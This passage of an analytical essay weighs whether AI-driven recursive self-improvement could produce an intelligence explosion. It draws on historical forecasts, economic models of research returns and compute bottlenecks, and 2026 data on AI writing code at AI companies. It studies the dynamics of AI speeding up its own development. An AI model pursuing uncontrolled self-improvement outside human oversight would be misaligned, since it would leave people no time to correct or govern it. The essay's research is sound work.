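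In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis placed the "knee" of the curve, the latest point at which growth could still seem to be taking off, at 13 per cent of the final level. From there, the quantity can grow only another 7.7-fold. Modis concluded that growth after Kurzweil's knee could be only about tenfold, far short of a billionfold increase.

The argument is sound for anything that really is at its knee. But the early part of an S-curve looks the same however high the ceiling is, so Modis can't tell from the shape alone how much growth remains. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he replies, as he did to Allen, that another technology takes over when one levels off. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth to keep computing on its exponential path. Modis treats the whole succession as one larger S-curve. He is right eventually, because growth has physical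 limits, but a ceiling far above human intelligence would not prevent a singularity in the sense Chalmers uses.

Modis proposed a way to settle the matter with dates. He had fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update with twenty more years of data, the exponential predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none, and counted this against the singularity. The test is weaker than it looks, because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone, and a later historian might well pick the arrival of deep learning in the 2010s. The S-curve puts the next milestone at around 2033, a date many believers in the singularity would accept, and Modis suggests it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and related fields.

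The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann denied in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that progress had accelerated at all. He compared his own life, which began in 1956, with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during her lifetime. He had seen the arrival of the computer and the contraceptive pill, and a Moon landing that led to little. He argued that the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 came from capitalism and the division of labour, and that economic growth isn't the same as technological progress.

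A commenter on the article started with the same impression, but changed his mind when he tried to list what had changed since 1957 and found so much, from pacemakers to container shipping. So Nordmann's comparison has the same problem as Kurzweil's chart, because each depends on which inventions the author thinks of. Nordmann's figure for child mortality is an exception because it measures an outcome. Child mortality fell so far in his grandmother's time that no later improvement could save as many lives.

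Nordmann also accused believers of applying Moore's law to fields where nobody had shown that it held. People with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts extrapolated that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann called this extrapolation mindless. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the pace of conversation. The enthusiasts' date was too early, but their forecast has held up better than Nordmann's ridicule of it.

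### The population that was due to become infinite

The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites as a warning is easier to test, because it came with an equation, a margin of error and an exact date. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois predicted in the journal *Science* that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

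They knew about S-curves. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. The paper argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population is better at overcoming nature and grows faster still. This is a feedback loop much like the one in an intelligence explosion, and it leads to hyperbolic growth. The team fitted its model to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years, and obtained:

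population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the final date. The typical error was only 7 per cent, and the team put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years either way. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population estimates of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

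The next table compares the equation with later United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1985 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | No finite value | About 8.3 |

For a generation after 1960, the real population was ahead of the equation's curve toward infinity. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and the population began to fall behind it only in about 1993. The Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* gives an estimated population of 8.3 billion for 2026. UA.News' *Von Foerster's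 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported afterwards that the date had passed without incident.

The population growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in the Slovenian article, said that von Foerster's picture was correct until it stopped being correct, and that nobody could have known this at the time. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents were having more of them. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

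Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. His paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population constant, and estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, mostly through couples' own decisions about how many children to have.

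His failure shows that a curve can fit past data well and still give a bad forecast. He had two thousand years of data and a plausible mechanism, and he extrapolated only 66 years ahead. The mechanism required better living conditions to keep leading to more people, and that stopped happening even though people remained as inventive as before.

The corresponding link in an intelligence explosion is between better AI and more AI research. It won't fail for the same reason, because a company can add artificial researchers by buying chips and copying a program, without depending on people to have children. But it could fail for another reason, so a forecaster has to examine each link in the loop, even if the curve has fitted well so far.

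### Forecasts in late 2026

Newer forecasts draw on surveys, prediction markets and detailed models, and usually include probabilities. They also don't all concern the same event, so two forecasters whose dates are twenty years apart may not disagree.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its forecasts on when there will be an automated coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at an AI company. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, this happens in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The group considered 2027 particularly likely but also gave considerable weight to later years. Its new model, published in December 2025, moved the automated coder to the early 2030s and superintelligence to about 2034. Its April 2026 update brought the dates closer again by assuming that the length of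 task AI can do doubles every four to four and a half months, which is faster than the long-run trend.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, people predict when two kinds of general AI will arrive. The weaker kind has to do well at tests of conversation, language and school mathematics, and master an old video game. The stronger kind must also pass a two-hour conversation test, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the stronger kind even if machines were already doing all the research at AI companies.

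The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a panel of AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. It asks about AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median respondent gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100, and the dates in the table are conditional on that. Together, the two answers imply that the experts see only about a 40 per cent chance of such AI by 2050.

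AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, separately, when machines could take over every occupation.

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weaker general AI | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Stronger general AI | October 2032 |
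| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence | About 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |

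The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed expected machines to do every task better than people 69 years before machines could do every occupation. Because occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were reacting to the wording. Their date for machines that are better at every task had also moved, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

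Only the AI Futures Project's superintelligence date comes close to a date for an intelligence explosion. In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers to suppose that machines could already do every task better than human workers. The median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. Most researchers who expect human-level AI by mid-century are therefore not predicting a sudden explosion when it arrives.

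The early enthusiasts were too optimistic, but forecasters have lately also underestimated progress. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of how AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13 per cent by June 2022, and the actual score was 50 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The Institute wrote in 2026 that the median expert on its panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on such tests.

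These mistakes give some reason to distrust the late dates in the table, but less than they might seem to. A mathematics problem has a definite answer, and developers can train a system on thousands of similar ones. Much professional work offers neither advantage, so forecasters could be far too late in their predictions about examinations and still be roughly right about jobs. The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction, and postponed its forecast for an automated coder by several years within nine months of publishing *AI 2027*.

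## What could slow the acceleration down?

A feedback loop speeds up only while each round of improvement adds enough to the next. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could keep this up while its intelligence grew a hundredfold or more:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as research goes on.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process.
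- Growth eventually meets physical limits.
- Huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance.

He argues that defenders of the explosion hypothesis have to overcome these obstacles and haven't, but he doesn't claim that the obstacles make an explosion physically impossible. Some could prevent an explosion from starting, while others could only limit how far it goes.

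### Is the claim extraordinary?

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone considers the evidence for it. Suppose the odds against an explosion start at 99 to 1, and someone finds evidence that is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The odds against it would still be about 10 to 1. A few suggestive arguments therefore can't make such a claim probable.

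The starting odds are hard to estimate. Von Foerster's population forecast is a warning against extrapolating accelerating growth. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a 1993 finding by the economist Michael Kremer that for most of the past million years, the world's population grew at a faster rate the larger it became. So accelerating growth has happened before and lasted a very long time, though population growth peaked at only about 2 per cent a year, in the 1960s. Researchers that a company can copy have no precedent, so predicting that progress will keep its usual pace once machines do the research also goes beyond the historical record. Thorstad is right to ask for strong evidence, but how strong it must be depends on his other four reasons.

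### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. Anglers catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent.

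The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known study of this pattern in 2020. They divided the growth rate of a technology by the amount of research behind it. For computer chips, they found that each researcher in 2014 contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971, so continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research. They found similar declines in other industries, and EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* quotes their conclusion that "ideas, and the exponential growth they imply, are getting harder to find".

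Thorstad thinks machines could not avoid this problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. He allows that machines might partly avoid one cause of the slowdown in human research. Each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything, and machines are good at handling large amounts of knowledge.

In an intelligence explosion, each advance adds more researchers, so progress can speed up even as new discoveries get harder to make. It accelerates if r, the number of times capability doubles when research effort doubles, is above 1.

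At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times from 1971 to 2014. An 18-fold rise in research is 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first number by the second gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold, even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The same economists' figures for the whole American economy imply an r of only about a third. The finding that ideas get harder to find is therefore compatible with an explosion in one field and a slowdown in another.

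Chip research wouldn't necessarily explode if AI took it over. Much of the money spent on it went to laboratories and equipment, which a program can't replace by thinking, and new designs are useless until a factory can make them.

Some defenders of an explosion doubt that ideas must get harder to find. Catalini, in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, appeals to the economist Martin Weitzman's theory of recombinant growth, in which inventors combine old ideas to make new ones. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred can form 19,900, so the supply of possible inventions grows faster than the stock of ideas. But most pairs are worthless, and someone has to find the good ones. Chip researchers had more ideas to combine every year, yet they became less productive. Machines might be much better at searching through the combinations, but that would amount to more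 research effort, which r already takes into account.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner points out that some of the biggest advances in machine learning were very simple, such as adding a network's input back to its output or correcting a mistake in earlier work. He concludes that AI can automate such research. He may be right, but one would also expect a run of simple discoveries early on, before researchers have used up the easy ones.

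### How large is r for AI software?

In principle, r is easy to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Software is more efficient when engineers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. For example, matching the language model GPT-2 took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019.

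Both numbers are uncertain. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency in the main stage of training rises 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Anson Ho and colleagues put it at threefold in 2024. For the whole process of building a model, another group estimated 3.5-fold in 2025, while Ho's estimate of 2026 is tenfold. Research effort is also hard to measure. The number of staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, but many of them aren't researchers, and laboratories don't publish how much computing power they use for each kind of research. The table gives the value of r that each estimate of efficiency implies if research effort doubles or triples every year.

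| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Published estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed the methods and studied the chess program Stockfish, whose developers publish the results of the games that test each change. They put r at about 0.8, with a margin of error that includes 1. Epoch AI's figure for image recognition was about 1.4. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) call this evidence imperfect and mixed, though it leaves an explosion possible.

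In a 2025 analysis published by Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were somewhat more confident, arguing that r could plausibly exceed 1 for AI software. In a companion paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, progress would slow sharply after AI took over the research, and at the top it would accelerate within the first few doublings.

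Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), they found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely. But as with chips, it doesn't show that r is below 1, because ideas can get harder to find more slowly than the number of researchers grows.

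Researchers disagree partly because they measure different kinds of software. Improving a chess program that is already far better than any human may be harder than improving a young technology. They also differ on how much progress they attribute to staff and how much to computers. If a laboratory triples both, and its software becomes three times as efficient, r is 1 for the two inputs together. Anyone who attributes the whole gain to the staff will overestimate how much software would improve if AI multiplied the researchers but not the computers. In Gundlach's figures, many improvements also seem to help mainly large models, so efficiency might rise more slowly if training runs stopped growing.

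Researchers also disagree about what counts as an improvement. A more capable AI can do research tasks that previously needed a human, while a more efficient one does the tasks it can already do with less compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an explosion requires enough of both. If AI needed less compute but became no more capable, people would still have to do the remaining tasks, which would limit the pace of research. Gains in capability alone would not be enough either, because a fixed stock of computers could run only so many artificial researchers.

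Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion and that efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. When he ran his model many times with different plausible values, 49 per cent of the runs produced an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other factors combined, excluding interactions he could not assign to a single factor. Better data on efficiency could therefore shift the odds considerably. The 49 per cent isn't an overall probability, because Tadepalli leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments.

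A high r isn't enough for an explosion today, since people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by the effect of better software on AI's capabilities and the effect of better AI on research effort. They calculate that, for an explosion, each extra point on the widely used Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the current gain at about 9 per cent. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

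### How much does extra computing power buy?

Thorstad's evidence that large inputs bring small gains comes from a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues. In games such as chess and tasks such as weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains. If intelligence depends on computing power in the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

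Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, as Ord pointed out. A lead of 400 rating points means odds of ten to one. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points. After ten doublings, a program has gained 600 points, which is linear progress, but its odds against its old self have risen exponentially, to about 32 to 1. That gain is still less than proportionate to the 1,024-fold increase in computing power, because the odds rise only with the square root of computing power.

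Progress in weather forecasting is slow largely because of how the atmosphere behaves. Small errors in measuring it double roughly every one and a half to two days as a forecast runs, so each extra day of useful forecasting requires about one and a half times as much precision. A day is a natural unit for measuring this progress, and a more intelligent forecaster would face the same difficulty. This limits what intelligence can achieve, but it is weak evidence about whether machines can design better machines.

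Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially. One candidate is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project assumes that this length doubles every few months. But the same AI systems have improved at a fairly steady rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Smith treats as the most common measure of capability. Each side can therefore cite a measure that supports its view.

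Measurements of language models are ambiguous in the same way. Thorstad notes that a model's error in predicting text follows a power law, falling less than proportionately as training compute increases. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times the compute reduced this error by only about 11 per cent. But a model with a slightly lower average error may be able to follow an argument that another model loses track of.

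The choice of scale matters little to whether the loop accelerates. Suppose that doubling software efficiency raises an AI's score by 5 points, and that a 5-point gain makes AI research 50 per cent more productive. Multiplying all the scores by ten would turn the gain into 50 points, but research would still become 50 per cent more productive. The score is only a step between better software and more research, so its scale cancels out when Cunningham and colleagues multiply the effects around the loop. Thompson's graphs therefore can't rule out an explosion in AI software, because they don't show how much a better program speeds up the search for the next one.

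Cunningham and colleagues point out that software efficiency could accelerate without capabilities accelerating too, for example if capabilities were near a ceiling. They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from broad ones useful elsewhere. A machine might become very good at making programs run faster, where a computer can check each result, without becoming much better at managing a hospital.

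### One slow step

If nine-tenths of the work in a ten-month project became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the project would still take a month. That is a tenfold speedup, and going any faster would require speeding up the remaining tenth.

Any work that machines can't speed up limits how much faster research can go overall. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that artificial researchers already work at about ten times human speed and never stop for nights or weekends, so each could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person. If they did nine-tenths of the work 50 times as fast, but the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 8.5 times as fast.

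Patel also argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where machines went from poor arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years, because in both fields a computer can check the answers. The comparison works for some research, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. But a computer can check a formal proof almost immediately, while testing a new AI design may mean training a large model for weeks, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that training.

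The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated production and research as collections of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the essential task that improves most slowly determines the pace of growth. Growth can become explosive if machines take over all the tasks, but it may not if an essential task remains for people, however good the machines are at everything else.

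Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may lack the "taste" to choose promising research questions, in which case extra machines would do more research than people could sensibly direct. Data might also run short, though Ho and colleagues argue that most advances in training methods let a model learn more from the same data.

Software could also slow progress, because training a model involves many programs and AI may improve some of them much more than others. If two programs each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. Some programs also have little room to improve, since one that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect these differences to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI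 can improve the part that is limiting it.

Defenders can reply that researchers would work on the slow step next. If they cut it from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, the limit rises from ten times the old speed to a hundred times. As Ord observed, even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Such a bottleneck might prevent an intelligence explosion in the strict sense but still leave governments very little time to react.

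### Can researchers replace computing power?

The bottleneck economists have studied most closely is compute for experiments. An AI laboratory that multiplied its researchers overnight would still have the same computers to test their ideas on. How much this would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A laboratory can largely make up for scarce computers with more or better thinking if σ is above 1, but not for long if σ is below 1.

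The next table uses the formula that Whitfill and Wu adopt for research effort, with equal weight on labour and compute. Compute stays the same while the number of researchers grows.

| Increase in researchers | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100-fold | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000-fold | 1 | 1.998 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

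If σ is below 1, effective research effort has a limit, so adding AI researchers can't keep speeding up progress. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one unaided, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the usual condition on r applies.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. If a family buys much more rice when rice becomes cheap compared with potatoes, it must be eating rice in place of potatoes. Similarly, compute has become far cheaper compared with researchers' wages, and the laboratories have bought so much more of it that it now takes up a larger share of their spending. The estimate was σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that researchers' work can easily take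 the place of compute.

But a laboratory's progress may depend less on its total compute than on how many experiments it can run at nearly the scale of its best models, because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. The models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though compute has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

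So the same 27 yearly observations from four companies support opposite conclusions, depending on what a laboratory needs compute for. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, because *The Information* had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but if the ratio has changed a lot, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. In Cunningham's paper, which they co-wrote, Whitfill and Wu call their own findings inconclusive.

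Neither estimate is believable in extreme cases. With σ near zero, a million brilliant researchers couldn't improve on the work of a few hundred by choosing their experiments more carefully. With σ at 2.58 and equal weights, a laboratory with no computers for experiments would still keep about a third of its normal research effort. Perhaps a laboratory can save a good deal of compute by thinking harder, but each further saving is more difficult. In that case, an AI that took over the research could speed it up considerably before the shortage of compute slowed it down.

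The best hope for avoiding the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers could reliably predict how a large model will behave from one a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand tests with the computing power now needed for one. A one-time improvement would raise the limit only once, so it wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at making such predictions. Making software more efficient doesn't help either, because although each experiment then needs less computing power, the laboratory can also train a more advanced model, which needs more advanced experiments.

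Laboratories can also buy more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson et al., 2026) describes two loops that could together overcome diminishing returns. Advances in one field of research help others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is already operating within AI companies, which spend their growing revenue on chips and data. But it is slower than a software loop because the chips have to be manufactured.

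### Physical limits

Thorstad expects self-improving AI to meet obstacles like those that have slowed progress in computer chips. Engineers can put only so much power through a circuit before it overheats. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Engineers may find ways around each of these limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look for them, and perhaps afterwards.

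A shortage of energy alone would soon stop the present growth in computing. If AI used 1 per cent of the world's electricity and its consumption tripled every year, it would need all of the world's electricity in just over four years. More efficient chips and new power stations would postpone this, but both take time to design and build.

An explosion in software doesn't need more chips or electricity in each round, so these limits wouldn't prevent it. But software has its own limits. Thorstad suggests that researchers may already be close to the best possible algorithms, since they have worked on search methods and neural networks for decades. The 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 is evidence that algorithms were far from the best possible in 2019. Children also learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, which suggests there is room for improvement.

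A limit has to take effect early to prevent an explosion. If r is already below 1, or if scarce compute is already holding back research, the loop never accelerates. A distant ceiling has little effect until late. The hyperbolic quantity in an earlier section started at 1 with growth of 10 per cent a year and reached infinity after ten years. If it faces a ceiling at 1,000, and its growth rate falls in proportion to how close it is to that ceiling, it still reaches 10 after about nine years. It reaches 500 less than a month later than it would have without the ceiling, and the slowdown becomes obvious only then.

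Ord makes the same point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He doubts that anyone who works on these models expects capability to become infinite. They claim that a hyperbola could describe progress well until capability approaches some upper bound. If that bound is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the hyperbola may describe most of the increase even if it is accurate for only a short period.

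Defenders argue that the bound is far above human level, because the human brain achieves its intelligence while fitting inside a skull and running on about 20 watts. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a processor performs billions of steps. He adds that nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, whereas signals between computers can approach the speed of light. A gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would supply 50 million brains. If engineers could build machines as efficient as a brain, physics would allow an enormous number of them, and probably much faster ones.

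This argument is strong on speed and numbers but weaker on the quality of thought, since the brain's energy use doesn't show whether a mind could be as far beyond a human as a human is beyond a mouse. But an explosion could have serious consequences without reaching that level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, discusses a century of technological progress in a few years, with new weapons of mass destruction among the possible results. Such progress might require only a very large number of machines that think about as well as the best human scientists, provided they could get the experiments done.

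## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI systems already write most of the code at one of the leading AI companies, so part of Good's feedback loop now exists. How close that loop is to an intelligence explosion depends on three quantities that people often confuse: the share of AI research that AI does, how much this speeds up research, and whether the speed-up is growing.

AI can do a large share of the work without making research any faster. If it writes most of a laboratory's code, but the engineers spend all the time they save looking for mistakes, the laboratory saves no time overall. Research can also speed up without causing an intelligence explosion. A laboratory that doubles its pace and stays there will make ten years of progress in five. If its pace doubles every year, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times the original, it will make 62 years of progress in the same time.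 An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing in roughly this way.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, according to its essay *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Google's parent company, Alphabet, says AI generates half of Google's new code.

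Counting code leaves out much of research, such as deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. It also doesn't measure the code's quality. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic found that Claude's code in late 2025 was somewhat worse than its engineers' code.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is broader and covers all of the company's AI research and development. Under human supervision, Claude led less than 1 per cent of that work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a bias in how Claude rates Claude's work could distort them. Even if accurate, the August figure doesn't imply a large speed-up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

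In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by the writer Benjamin Todd. It has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Claude's share of the research can't exceed 100 per cent, so its growth has to slow, and the last tasks AI takes over will probably be the hardest.

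OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express noted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

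Both companies were assessing their own products. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provided an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and the authors may have been especially strict about work on their own subject. Still, the agents succeeded at writing and running programs, where a computer can check much of the work, and failed where someone had to judge the quality of the research.

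### How much faster does AI make people?

The most reliable way to measure a speed-up is to decide at random whether a developer may use AI on each task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has run such trials with open-source programmers. In early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

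By late 2025 the effect had probably reversed. Programmers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. People who rely on AI every day have little reason to join a trial that takes it away for half of their tasks, so this kind of trial becomes less accurate as AI becomes more useful.

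Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions. In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed their work. The median answers were that the tools had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. This gap makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing before. On one version of the question, respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. They expected this to reach 2.5 by March 2027, a smaller proportional increase than in the year before.

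Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In March 2026 the company surveyed 130 of them, and the median respondent estimated that a model called Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thought the real number was a bit lower. By October, employees who answered informal Slack polls put their gain at about twelvefold, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

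The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the increase meant for research, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could achieve.

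Research output grows less than the amount of code because code is only one input to research. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code produces twice as much research. But Kwa's assumption about quality is doubtful, since an AI may write a long program where a person would have written a short one. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

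### METR's investigation of Anthropic

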